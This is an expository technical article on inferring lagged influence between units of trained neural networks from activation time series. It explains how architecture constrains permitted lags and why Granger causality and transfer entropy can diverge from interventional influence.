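# Inferring lagged influence between units of trained neural networks from activation time series

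## Activation time series and the lags that a network's wiring permits

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the weights, which are the coefficients in those operations, and they stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. When the input is a sequence, such as a sentence or a sound recording, the network computes new activations at each step. Storing them gives one time series per unit, much as electrodes in a brain give one voltage trace per site.

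Inferring lagged influence means using activation time series to work out which components affect which others, and after how many steps. Many of the methods come from the study of brain recordings, and few people have tried them on trained artificial networks. Unlike neuroscientists, who rarely have a wiring diagram of the tissue they study, engineers of artificial networks know every connection and can use this knowledge to rule out many lags before recording any activations.

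### Units and their series

A unit is anything that has one number per time step, such as a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature or a group of neurons. Its activation time series is the sequence of those numbers. If a change in one unit alters another unit k steps later, the influence has a lag of k. A lagged edge is a directed link with its own lag and strength, and the lag graph is the set of lagged edges that a method infers.

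A neuron's activation is a single number at each step, but an attention head outputs a vector. Heads are components of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each token a head gathers information from earlier ones to produce its output. To get one number per token, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, took the vector's length, the L2 norm. They gave language models prompts from six categories of cognitive task, let each model write a reply of 100 tokens, and stored the length of every head's output at every token of the reply. That gives 100 numbers per head per prompt. This measure misses changes in direction, so a head whose output changes direction but keeps its length produces a flat series.

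Neurons have a different defect, which is that one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it, has to smear each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train on stored activations to undo the mixing. It takes the vector x(t) at token t, computes from it a much longer list f(t) of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original as

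x̂(t) = D f(t) + b.

Each column of D is a direction in activation space. A direction together with its number fⱼ(t) is a feature, and fⱼ(t) over successive tokens is that feature's time series. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, while a penalty or a fixed budget keeps the number of active features low. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features in its experiments, with a budget of 20 active features per token.

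A standard SAE handles each token on its own. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, showed that its training objective amounts to an assumption that features are independent from one token to the next. Real activations do depend on earlier tokens. In two pretrained language models run on text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, they found that a context of 500 tokens accounts for up to 80% of the variance of the current activation vector. The correlation between a position and earlier positions also changed along the text. This second finding is the bigger problem for fitting a lag graph to features, because a relation that holds near the start of a document may not hold further on.

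### Which sequences count as time

The natural time axis of a recurrent network is the recurrent step, at which the same units update from their own previous values. In a transformer that processes a text, the time axis is the token position, and *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fits lagged edges between features along it. The generation step is also a token position, but the model has written the tokens itself, as in the 100-token replies above. Spiking networks, whose neurons emit all-or-nothing pulses as biological neurons do, run in simulated time, which *DelRec* (Queant, Rançon and colleagues, 2025) divides into discrete steps.

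Layer depth gives an order, since a network computes layer 1 before layer 2, but it cannot serve as the time axis. A neuron in layer 3 produces one value per token and has no value in layer 4. A lagged edge also means that the source affects the target k steps later repeatedly, for example at step 10 and again at step 50. Effects between layers don't repeat in this way because each layer has its own weights. Influence from layer 3 on layer 7 at the same token is therefore a directed edge of lag 0 on the token axis. A method that assumes every effect takes at least one step cannot represent it.

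The exception is a network that applies one layer repeatedly, where depth can serve as the time axis. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) mentions one such network, the Universal Transformer, which shares its parameters between layers and so is recurrent in depth.

Some tables of activations have no time axis. The activity matrix in Ostojic and Fusi's (2023) review of trained network models, *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, lists each neuron's response in each experimental condition. Shuffling the conditions loses no information, so a lag between two of the matrix's columns has no meaning.

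### Why infer influence when the weights are on file

Ostojic and Fusi stress that trained networks are fully observable, because an experimenter has access to both their activity and their connectivity. This raises the question of what is gained by inferring influence from activity.

Weights show which paths exist but not which ones a given input uses. Attention is the clearest case, because the amount of information that passes from one token to another depends on the text (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore look for circuits one prompt at a time. A model also may not use all its capacity on every input. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small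 part of the computational graph, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the head of the output distribution, meaning the most probable next tokens.

With features there is the further difficulty that no weight connects one to another. The model contains neurons and heads, and the SAE's features are directions laid over them. One can compute a substitute, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight: the inner product of the direction that the source feature writes and the direction that the target feature reads. (Their features come from a relative of the SAE, the cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the output of a layer's neurons.) Virtual weights turn out to be noisy. Millions of features share the same channel, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them, and it never affects anything. For a feature that promotes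 the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers then multiplied each virtual weight Vᵢⱼ, from source i to target j, by a statistic of the recorded activations a,

E[aⱼ aᵢ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is the average over the data, and many more of the top connections made sense. This is a case in which recordings supply something that the weights lack. The correction has its own weakness, since some extremely small virtual weights came out strong merely because the two features often fire together. It is also a lag-zero statistic, which compares the two features at the same token.

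The last reason is that recordings are incomplete. Few people store every activation of a large model over long texts, and features never reconstruct the activations fully, however many there are. Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Influence can pass through the unreconstructed remainder, which has no time series.

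An experimenter who has the network can also compute derivatives, or intervene by setting a unit's activation by hand and recording what changes downstream. Ameisen and colleagues do both. They compute the effect of each active feature on each later one for a single prompt, holding the attention patterns fixed, and then perturb features to check the result. But the graph describes only that prompt, and even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Time-series inference provides weaker evidence, but it summarizes many inputs and requires only running the model and saving the activations.

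### Recurrent networks: one step at a time

The simplest recurrent network updates its vector of activations h by

h(t) = φ(W h(t−1) + U x(t)),

where x(t) is the input at step t, W and U are weight matrices, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The right-hand side contains h(t−1) and no older value of h. Every direct edge between units therefore has a lag of exactly 1. Its strength is a derivative,

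∂hᵢ(t)/∂hⱼ(t−1) = φ′(zᵢ(t)) Wᵢⱼ,

with zᵢ(t) the sum that enters φ for unit i. The table of these derivatives for all pairs of units is the Jacobian. To get the effect at lag 2 one multiplies two successive Jacobians, and each entry of the product is a sum over every unit that could have stood in the middle. Longer lags need more factors. Information from position i can reach position j only through a chain of j−i states, as Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, remark of classical recurrent networks.

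Suppose unit A drives unit B with weight 0.5, B drives C with weight 0.4, and there are no other connections. The experimenter records A and C but not B. In the linear case, where φ leaves its argument unchanged, raising A by 1 at step t−2 raises B by 0.5 at t−1 and C by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at t. The correct finding from the two recorded series is an edge from A to C with lag 2 and strength 0.2. W has no direct connection from A to C, but an intervention on A would confirm the influence. A lag graph over some of the units can therefore be right about influence even when its edges don't match the wiring. Ameisen and colleagues also use multiplication in their graphs, scoring an indirect path between features as the product of the edges along it.

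If φ is nonlinear, the factor of 0.2 can change over time. The rectifier leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a small change in A shifts C by 0.2 times as much when the sums at B and C are both positive, and has no effect on C when either is negative. The hyperbolic tangent has a slope of at most 1, so the factor is at most 0.2.

A missing unit distorts the lags more if it has memory. If B has a connection to itself of weight 0.9, A affects C at lag 2 with strength 0.2, at lag 3 with 0.18, at lag 4 with 0.162, and so on, although every connection in the network still has a delay of one step. Subsampling the record also shifts lags. Keeping only every second step of a linear network replaces the entries of W with those of W². In the original chain, where B has no connection to itself, the edge from A to B then disappears, and the indirect influence of A on C appears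 as a direct edge with a lag of one recorded step.

### Transformers on fixed text

A decoder-only transformer, the kind that predicts the next token, is a stack of layers. Write x(l, t) for the vector that leaves layer l at position t. To compute x(l+1, t), the attention heads of layer l+1 form a query from x(l, t), and a key and a value from x(l, s) for each position s up to and including t. The match between the query and each key decides how much of the corresponding value goes into a weighted sum. The layer adds the result to x(l, t), and a block of ordinary neurons then works on position t alone. It follows that

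x(l+1, t) is a function of x(l, 1), …, x(l, t), and of nothing else.

A unit can directly influence units in the next layer at every lag from 0 to t−1, or up to the length of the attention window if the model has a limited one. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the same answer for any higher target layer. No lag is open when the target lies in the same layer as the source or a lower one, with one exception described below. Fan and colleagues state that in a standard transformer the representation at layer l can draw on past representations only from layers below l, and that a submodule never looks at its own output. Oncescu and colleagues explain that this is because the model computes keys and values from a layer's input, not its output. The exception is that attention heads can affect the neurons of the block that follows them in the same layer, at the same position and so at lag 0, though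 two heads in one layer cannot affect each other.

"Lag" has a slightly different meaning in a transformer than in a recurrent network. In a recurrent network, a lag of 5 means that a signal took five time steps to travel. A transformer can process all positions of a text in parallel, and an attention head can reach back five positions in one operation, so the lag is a distance in the text rather than a travel time. The lag also does not identify the signal's route. Between layer 2 and layer 6, a lag of 5 can be divided among the four layers in 56 ways, not counting the choice of heads within each layer.

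When the tokens come from a fixed document rather than from the model, layer 8 at position 40 cannot affect layer 8 at position 41 or any later position. Someone who fits a model to the activation series can impose this constraint with a structural mask, a table of the connections that the fitted model may use. Without the mask, the fitted model will readily include connections that the network's wiring rules out.

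Luo and colleagues, for example, recorded layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, two openly available language models, on documents from the Pile, and trained standard SAEs on the recordings. After a feature fired, the activation vector stayed tilted towards that feature's direction for a number of tokens that varied widely between features. They then tried to improve the SAE's reconstruction at token t by adding in the feature activations from τ tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per feature for each lag τ. On held-out text, this recovered part of the SAE's reconstruction error, though less as τ grew. At lag 1, most of the fitted weights were positive. The improvement disappeared when they took the earlier activations from shuffled text, made by joining sentences from different documents.

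Thus, in real language models, a layer's past activations carry information about its later ones, as a comparison with a shuffled control shows. Yet on fixed text, the wiring prevents layer 8 from affecting its own later activations. The resemblance between the earlier and later vectors must have another source, and the obvious one is the earlier tokens and lower layers that both vectors draw from. These act as a common driver, a third signal that makes one series predict another without influencing it. The shuffled control does not rule out this explanation, because shuffling also breaks the shared context.

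### Text that the model writes itself

During generation, the token that the model samples at position t becomes its input at position t+1. This makes edges within a layer, and from higher layers to lower ones, possible at lags of 1 or more. For example, a change in layer 8 at position t alters the layers above it at the same position, which alters the probabilities of the next token. If the model samples a different token as a result, every layer at t+1, including layer 8, receives a different input.

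Influence that travels through the generated text depends on the choice of a single token at each step. If the model always takes the most probable token, a small change in layer 8 usually leaves that choice the same and has no effect on later positions through this route. Occasionally it changes the token, and the rest of the text then diverges. The derivative through the choice is zero almost everywhere, so a Jacobian misses this kind of influence. Detecting it requires an intervention large enough to change the token, followed by fresh generation.

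The correct lag graph depends on whether later tokens were free to change, and the activation series alone are not enough to determine this. If a model writes 100 tokens and is then given the same prompt and those 100 tokens as fixed text, the two recordings match apart from rounding errors, because activations depend only on the tokens so far. Yet layer 8 could influence its own later activations only in the first run, where its output affected which tokens came next. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded during generation, so same-layer influence was possible in their series, but they treated the links between heads as undirected and made no claim about which head leads.

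### Layers that carry a state, and wires that carry a delay

The ban on influence within a layer belongs to the standard transformer and not to language models in general. A state-space layer keeps a running state instead of looking back over stored positions. In the form that Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give for Mamba-2, an earlier member of the same family, the update is

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ, with output yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ,

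where xₜ is the layer's input at token t and αₜ is a number between 0 and 1. The state at one token enters the state at the next, on fixed text as much as on generated text. An effect at lag k has the strength of the k intervening values of α multiplied together; with α steady at 0.9, about 35% of a change survives ten tokens. But αₜ depends on the current token, so a single word can cut the memory short, and the same edge is strong in one sentence and weak in another.

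The version of Mamba determines which entries of the state can affect one another. In Mamba-2, all entries shrink by the same factor, so each carries over only to itself. Mamba-1 works the same way, except that each entry has its own decay rate. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-3 adds a rotation that depends on the input. The rotation mixes pairs of entries, so an entry can affect its partner one step later. Mamba-3 also feeds the previous token's input into the state update, so the layer below can directly affect the state at a lag of 1.

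The choice of units matters here because the output yₜ₋₁ does not appear in the state-space layer's update. If only the layer's outputs are recorded, and not its state, past outputs will predict later ones, but changing an output while holding the text fixed will not affect the same layer's later outputs. The state is the common driver of both. Lahoti and colleagues list several large hybrid models that contain Mamba-2 layers or similar ones, so the permitted lags can differ from one layer of a model to the next.

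Researchers have also changed the transformer itself. Oncescu and colleagues compute the keys and values for later positions from a layer's own output, which adds direct edges within a layer at every lag of 1 or more. They trained models of 150 million and 300 million parameters this way on ordinary web text. The Feedback Transformer of Fan and colleagues merges the vectors of all layers at a position into one memory vector, which every layer reads at later positions. Even the top layer can therefore influence the bottom one without any sampled token in between.

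In all these designs the delays follow from the architecture. Some spiking networks have delays as parameters in their own right. By convention a recurrent connection in such a network takes one tick, a fixed unit delay, as *Combining Convolution and Delay Learning in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Queant and colleagues replaced this with

input to neuron i at tick t = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t − (1 + dⱼ)),

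where Sⱼ is 1 when neuron j fires and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the delay dⱼ along with the weight wᵢⱼ. A layer of N neurons has N such delays, or N² in the variant that gives each connection its own. During training the delays are fractional, and the method splits a spike between the two nearest ticks; afterwards it rounds each delay to a whole number. The researchers trained these networks on spoken commands, on images presented pixel by pixel, on two further sequence benchmarks and on a chaotic time series. In the finished network the lag of every connection is a number that one can look up.

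The lag between two series of spikes can still be longer than the lag of the connection. A neuron in these experiments adds its input to a membrane potential, which leaks away gradually and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. A pulse may arrive after 1 + d ticks but trigger a spike only some ticks later, when a second pulse adds to it. The potential is an unrecorded unit with memory, like B with its connection to itself. If the experimenter records only spikes, a connection with a single delay appears as a spread of lags starting at 1 + d.

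## Lagged prediction and lagged influence

When a spiking connection has a single delay, earlier spikes in the recording can still predict later ones across a spread of lags. People use "influence" for the delay in the wiring, for this predictive relationship, and for the change that follows when an experimenter sets a unit's activation directly. Most methods that infer a lag graph from activation time series measure prediction, but someone who wants to explain or alter a network's behaviour usually needs to know what setting a unit would do.

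### Prediction, structure and intervention

Predictive influence goes back to an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which the economist Clive Granger made precise in 1969. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the full definition. One predicts a target series i twice, once from the past of every series in the model and once without the past of series j. If leaving out j makes the error variance larger, j Granger-causes i. The usual measure of strength is

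F(j→i) = ln [ error variance without j / error variance with j ],

which is zero when the past of j adds nothing.

The predictions require a model, most often the vector autoregression

x(t) = Φ₁ x(t−1) + … + Φₚ x(t−p) + e(t),

where x(t) lists all the series at step t, each Φₖ is a table of coefficients, and e(t) is noise. If the entry of Φₖ that leads from j to i is not zero, the lag graph has an edge from j to i with lag k. A pairwise test puts only i and j in the model, while a conditional test includes all the recorded series.

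Transfer entropy expresses the same idea without a linear model. It is the amount by which the past of j reduces the uncertainty about the next value of i, for someone who already knows the past of i:

T(j→i) = H(xᵢ(t) | past of i) − H(xᵢ(t) | past of i, past of j),

where H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It too has a conditional version, in which both terms also include the pasts of other series. Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, showed that the two approaches coincide when the variables are Gaussian. In that case T is half of F.

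Structural influence is a property of the network's own equations. One can look up the weight of a connection, or compute the Jacobian entry at lag k,

∂xᵢ(t) / ∂xⱼ(t−k),

which, unlike the weight, varies with the input and holds only for small changes.

Interventional influence is the change in the target when someone sets the source. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes do(X = x) for the act of forcing X to take the value x, as opposed to observing that it has that value. The effect of moving the source from v′ to v is then

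E[xᵢ(t) | do(xⱼ(t−k) = v)] − E[xᵢ(t) | do(xⱼ(t−k) = v′)],

where E is an average over inputs. In a trained network an experimenter can carry this out exactly, by running the same input again with one activation overwritten. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) lists three ways to do it: fixing a neuron at a value such as zero, replacing the computation of a group of units by a different function, or patching in the value that the unit had on another input.

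These quantities can conflict even in a network of two units. Suppose the source s connects to the target with weight 1, the target at time t is max(0, s(t−1) − 1), and s stays between 0 and 0.8 throughout the recordings. The Jacobian entry is 0 at every recorded step because the input to the target's rectifier is always negative. The source also doesn't help predict the target, which is always 0. But setting the source to 3 makes the target 2 at the next step.

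The opposite disagreement occurs when two routes cancel. If a source reaches a target through one unit with strength 0.2 and through another with strength −0.2, all the weights are non-zero, but changing the source in a linear network does not change the target. Causal inference from data usually excludes such cases by an assumption called faithfulness. Salehkaleybar, Etesami and colleagues (2017) defend this assumption in *Learning Vector Autoregressive Models with Latent Processes* by arguing that a small change to the coefficients would break the cancellation. Their argument is reasonable for coefficients that arise by chance, but less so for weights that come from training.

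### A common driver

The most important disagreement is prediction without influence. Let h be a unit with mean 0 and variance 1, whose values at different steps are independent. Two other units follow it with different delays:

a(t) = h(t−1) + noise,
b(t) = h(t−2) + noise.

Each noise term has variance 0.25 and is independent of everything else. Neither a nor b has any effect on the other.

An experimenter who records only a and b regresses b(t) on a(t−1). Since a(t−1) = h(t−2) + noise, both variables contain h(t−2), so their covariance is var(h) = 1. Each has variance 1.25. The regression coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and R², the share of the variance of b that the regression accounts for, is 1/(1.25 × 1.25) = 0.64. The error variance falls from 1.25 to 0.45, so F = ln(1.25/0.45) ≈ 1.02, and for Gaussian signals the transfer entropy is about 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. In the other direction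 both measures are zero, because the past of b contains only values of h that are too old to help predict a. The inferred lag graph has a single arrow, from a to b, with a lag of 1.

Reading the arrow from a to b as influence gives the wrong prediction for interventions on a. If an experimenter observes a(t−1) = 3, the best prediction of b(t) is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, but setting a(t−1) to 3 leaves the mean of b(t) at 0. More data doesn't correct this error, because it only brings the estimated coefficient closer to 0.8.

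If the experimenter also recorded h, adding h(t−2) as a predictor removes the effect. The coefficient of h(t−2) is then 1 and that of a(t−1) is 0, because a(t−1) helps predict b(t) only as a noisy copy of h(t−2).

A transformer could produce this pattern with two attention heads, one that copies a feature from the previous token and another that copies it from two tokens back. Elvira gives a physiological example with the same structure, in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure. A record that omits breathing can show a link between heart rate and blood pressure.

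### Granger's reading and Pearl's objection

According to *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023), Granger acknowledged in 1988 that Granger causality does not imply true causality in general. He and the economist Paul Newbold suggested that "temporally related" might be a better term, in a passage that appears in Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word "cause" means*. Neuroscientists who use the method tend to interpret it the same way. In *Granger Causality Analysis in Neuroscience and Neuroimaging*, Seth, Barrett and Barnett (2015) describe it as a "statistical, predictive notion of causality".

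If the arrow from a to b is read as a claim about prediction, it is correct, because a helps forecast b in these two recordings. It would be a mistake to conclude from the arrow that changing a would change b.

Pearl objects that no refinement can turn an associational statement into a causal one. He calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal otherwise. By this definition, Granger causality and transfer entropy are associational, because they are defined from error variances and entropies, which are properties of that distribution.

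The two followers of h illustrate his point. Take a second system, in which a is pure noise with variance 1.25 and really does drive b:

b(t) = 0.8 a(t−1) + noise with variance 0.45.

Here too a and b have variance 1.25, b(t) and a(t−1) have covariance 1, and every other covariance between different steps or units is zero. If all the signals are Gaussian, recordings of a and b from the two systems have the same distribution, so no statistic of those recordings can distinguish the systems. But setting a to 3 changes the average of b to 2.4 in one system and has no effect on it in the other.

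According to Pearl, every causal conclusion depends on a causal assumption that observational data cannot test, and a larger sample does not make the conclusion less sensitive to that assumption. For a trained network, some of these assumptions are known facts about the wiring. If a and b are in the same layer of a standard transformer that reads fixed text, there can be no edge between them. But if a is in layer 3 and b is in layer 6, the wiring permits an edge at lag 1, so a structural mask would not remove the false arrow.

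### From prediction to influence

The step from "the past of the source predicts the target" to "the source influences the target" needs at least these premises:

1. Every signal that drives both the source and the target is among the predictors.
2. The lags in the model include those at which the source and the drivers act.
3. The fitted function has the right form.
4. The inputs made the units vary enough for their effects to show.
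5. No predictor is a copy of another.

If all five premises hold, a non-zero coefficient at lag k means that changing the source while holding the other predictors fixed would change the target k steps later. Each premise is open to objection.

Common drivers are the normal case in a language model, because all the units respond to the same text. Unlike a neuroscientist, the experimenter can record every one of these drivers, but including them all is hard because the resulting statistical model is so large. A vector autoregression has a coefficient for every pair of series at every lag, so a dictionary of 16,384 features with ten lags requires about 2.7 billion coefficients.

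The regression also needs accurate values of the driver. Suppose only a reconstruction of h is available, such as one from an SAE, with an error variance of 0.25. The reconstruction of h(t−2) and the value a(t−1) are then equally informative about h(t−2), and the regression gives each a coefficient of 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44, so the false effect of a is smaller but does not disappear.

Repeating the analysis on other data is a weak safeguard against false links caused by hidden drivers. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, point out that if a hidden driver acts the same way in every environment, the false link is as stable across environments as a true one. They instead use data from before and after interventions that change some of the observed mechanisms but not the hidden pathways. They tested this method on synthetic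 and real-world time series.

The choice of lags matters even when the driver is in the model. If the experimenter includes h only at lag 1, the predictor h(t−1) is unrelated to b(t), and the coefficient of a stays at 0.8. Elvira describes two further errors from including too few lags. The coefficients at short lags can absorb effects that belong to longer ones, which creates false edges, and an influence spread over many lags can be too weak to detect at any one of them. Both errors are a particular risk in transformers, because attention can reach back to the start of the text and there is no natural maximum lag.

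Lags can also be too short for standard Granger causality, which uses only past values and so misses any effect that takes place within one time step. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of rain that reaches a stream within hours when the records are daily. The lag-0 edges between a transformer's layers also act within one time step. Elvira mentions a stronger version of the test that also uses present values. The order in time then no longer shows which unit is the source, but in a transformer the order of the layers does.

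Objections to the form of the fitted function apply mainly to linear models. If the target is the square of the source's previous value, and the source is distributed symmetrically around zero, the linear coefficient is zero even though the source fully determines the target. The wrong form can also create false edges. Suppose h is Gaussian and units a and b both respond to its square, so that a(t) = h(t−1)² + noise and b(t) = h(t−2)² + noise. A linear model that predicts b(t) and includes h at the right lag still gives a(t−1) a coefficient of about 0.89, although a does not influence b, because h is uncorrelated with its square.

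In *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) avoid the linear assumption by defining a source as having no Granger-causal effect if changing its past, with everything else held constant, never changes the prediction function's output. They fit this function with small neural networks and tested them on simulated series, gene-expression data and recordings of human movement. Transfer entropy doesn't assume a particular form for the relationship, but James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) showed in *Information Flows?* that its pairwise version can miss two sources that act only jointly.

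A vector autoregression also assumes that the same coefficients apply at every step, but Lubana and colleagues found that the correlations between positions change over the course of a text.

The amount of variation depends on the choice of inputs. A feature that responds to French text may stay at zero throughout an English corpus, so its effects won't appear in the recordings. Similarly, the recordings don't show that the source of the unit behind a closed rectifier would have moved that unit if set to 3. A missing edge therefore means only that the source had no visible effect when the network ran on these inputs. The premise about variation and the one about copies are harder to satisfy in trained networks than in brains.

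### Networks without noise

In a vector autoregression, the term e(t) gives each series some variation of its own. The regression could distinguish whether b followed a or h because a(t−1) differed from h(t−2) by a's own noise.

A trained network usually has no such term. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats the input as the only random element, with every activation a fixed function of it, so that the same input and the same intervention always give the same result. (A token that the model samples counts as part of the input.) The closest thing to noise in such a network is the rest of the input. If a responds to some aspect of the text that neither h nor b responds to, that aspect plays the part of noise in a. If there is no such aspect and b has no noise either, then a(t−1), h(t−2) and b(t) are all equal. The model

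b(t) = α a(t−1) + β h(t−2)

then fits perfectly whenever α + β = 1, and adding h no longer removes the effect of a.

*Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio* (2015) notes that Granger excluded deterministic systems from his formalism. One reason to exclude them is that when the predictors completely determine the target, the error variance in the denominator of the formula for F is zero, which makes the ratio infinite or undefined.

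Transfer entropy has the same problem. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, consider a target whose next value is an exact function of its present value and the source's. They prove that, for continuous variables under mild conditions, the transfer entropy is either zero or infinite, so it can show whether there is a dependence but not how strong it is. The finite values computed in practice come from limited samples and rounding. Adding noise makes the values finite but not informative. For one family of functions, noise of size ε gave ln(1/ε) for every function in the family. When both variables were rounded to a grid, the values did rank the functions sensibly in their simulations of one-dimensional maps, although the general formula remains a conjecture.

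The theorem applies directly to a recurrent network that runs without input. In a language model, transfer entropy can't be infinite, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and so a unit can take only finitely many values. But on fixed text, every transfer entropy may be zero. This happens if every text gives the target at least a slightly different value, because the target's own past then identifies the whole text so far and no other unit can add information. In practice, the result depends on how coarsely the calculation rounds the activations.

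Transfer entropy can also miss strong influence in a deterministic system when the system's behaviour is regular. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Much of the row settles into a pattern that repeats every few steps. In those regions a cell's own past predicts its next value almost perfectly, so the transfer entropy from its neighbour is close to zero, even though setting the neighbour to a different value would have changed the cell.

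Over the whole simulation, the average transfer entropy from the left-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the other neighbour. A measure of the effect of imposed values gave 0.523 bits. This effect was estimated mostly from observed states instead of by imposing values, which is possible here because a cell's neighbourhood fully determines its next state. A recurrent network that has settled into a cycle, or a language model that repeats one phrase, would give the same kind of result, because its units drive one another at every step but the recordings contain little evidence of that influence.

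### Exact copies

Suppose two units copy the same source, so that c₁(t) = c₂(t) = s(t−1), and the target reads only one of them:

y(t) = 0.6 c₁(t−1).

The recordings satisfy

y(t) = β₁ c₁(t−1) + β₂ c₂(t−1) + β₃ s(t−2)

for every choice of coefficients that add up to 0.6. Several lag graphs therefore fit without any error, although they imply different results for an experimenter who raises one copy by 1 and leaves the other alone.

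| Lag graph | Prediction error | Change in y after raising c₁ | Change in y after raising c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ → y, lag 1, strength 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| c₂ → y, lag 1, strength 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c₁ → y and c₂ → y, lag 1, strength 0.3 each | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| s → y, lag 2, strength 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the graph in the top row matches the wiring. If s varies independently from step to step, s, c₁ and c₂ each predict y in a pairwise Granger test. In a conditional test on all the series, none of them does, because leaving one out doesn't worsen the prediction while another carries the same values. According to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019), one of Granger's two principles was that a cause contains information about its effect that is not available elsewhere. A copied unit violates that principle however strongly it drives the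 target. James and colleagues describe the same property in transfer entropy, where conditioning on a second source removes any information the two sources share.

Researchers often add a penalty on the size of the coefficients to get a sparse graph. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values cannot distinguish the four graphs here, since that sum is 0.6 for all of them. A penalty on the sum of their squares picks out one solution, but it wrongly spreads the strength equally over s, c₁ and c₂.

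Transformers contain exact copies by design. If a layer adds nothing to its input vector along some direction, the component in that direction is identical before and after the layer. Near-copies cause a milder form of the problem. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.99, the data still determine a unique pair of coefficients, but in an ordinary regression with noise in the target, each estimate has about 50 times the variance it would have with uncorrelated predictors. The experimenter therefore needs about 50 times as many steps to reach the same precision.

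If c₁ and c₂ are exact copies, no number of steps is enough. The experimenter has to find inputs on which they differ, if any exist, or set each one by hand in turn. Setting them by hand gives a different pair of results for every graph in the table.

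## Delays attached to factors and delays attached to edges

When many units copy one source with different delays, an alternative to looking for edges between the copies is to model the source itself. The source becomes a latent factor, an unobserved signal that drives several observed units. Each link from a factor to a unit then has a strength, called a loading, and a lag:

xᵢ(t) = Σₖ Bᵢₖ fₖ(t − Lᵢₖ) + noise,

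where fₖ is factor k, Bᵢₖ is its loading on unit i, and Lᵢₖ is the number of steps it takes to arrive there. Zhang, Cucuringu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Detection of Lead-Lag Relationships in Lagged Multi-Factor Models*, use this model mainly for financial returns, where a factor might be a market-wide movement that reaches some shares before others.

The vector autoregression has no factors. Written out for a single unit, it is

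xᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Σ_τ Aᵢⱼ(τ) xⱼ(t − τ) + noise,

and every pair of units has its own delays. It is easy to mistake one model for the other, because in both of them the past of one unit predicts another. They disagree about what happens when an experimenter changes a unit.

### One factor or a chain of edges

Suppose a factor f reaches unit 1 at once, unit 2 after two steps and unit 3 after five:

x₁(t) = f(t) + noise,
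x₂(t) = f(t−2) + noise,
x₃(t) = f(t−5) + noise.

As before, f has variance 1 and independent values at different steps, and each noise term is independent with variance 0.25. Unit 2 lags unit 1 by 2 steps, unit 3 lags unit 2 by 3, and unit 3 lags unit 1 by 5. Each pair's correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8 at its own lag and zero at all others. The lags must add up (2 + 3 = 5) because each is the difference between two of the factor's delays.

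Now remove the factor and connect the units in a chain:

x₂(t) = 0.8 x₁(t−2) + noise,
x₃(t) = 0.8 x₂(t−3) + noise,

with enough noise to give every unit a variance of 1.25 again. The correlations peak at lags 2, 3 and 5, exactly as they did with the factor.

Noise private to unit 2 reaches unit 3 in the chain but not in the factor model. In the chain, this noise is part of x₂, so it arrives three steps later at 0.8 times its size, whereas in the factor model unit 3 receives only f. The noise unit 2 adds also lowers the peak correlation between units 1 and 3 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the chain, compared with 0.8 in the factor model.

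The heights identify the system only if these two are the only candidates. If we add a direct edge from unit 1 to unit 3 with a lag of 5 and give both edges into unit 3 a strength of 0.44, all three correlations become 0.8. With Gaussian signals, this system's recordings then have the same distribution as the factor model's.

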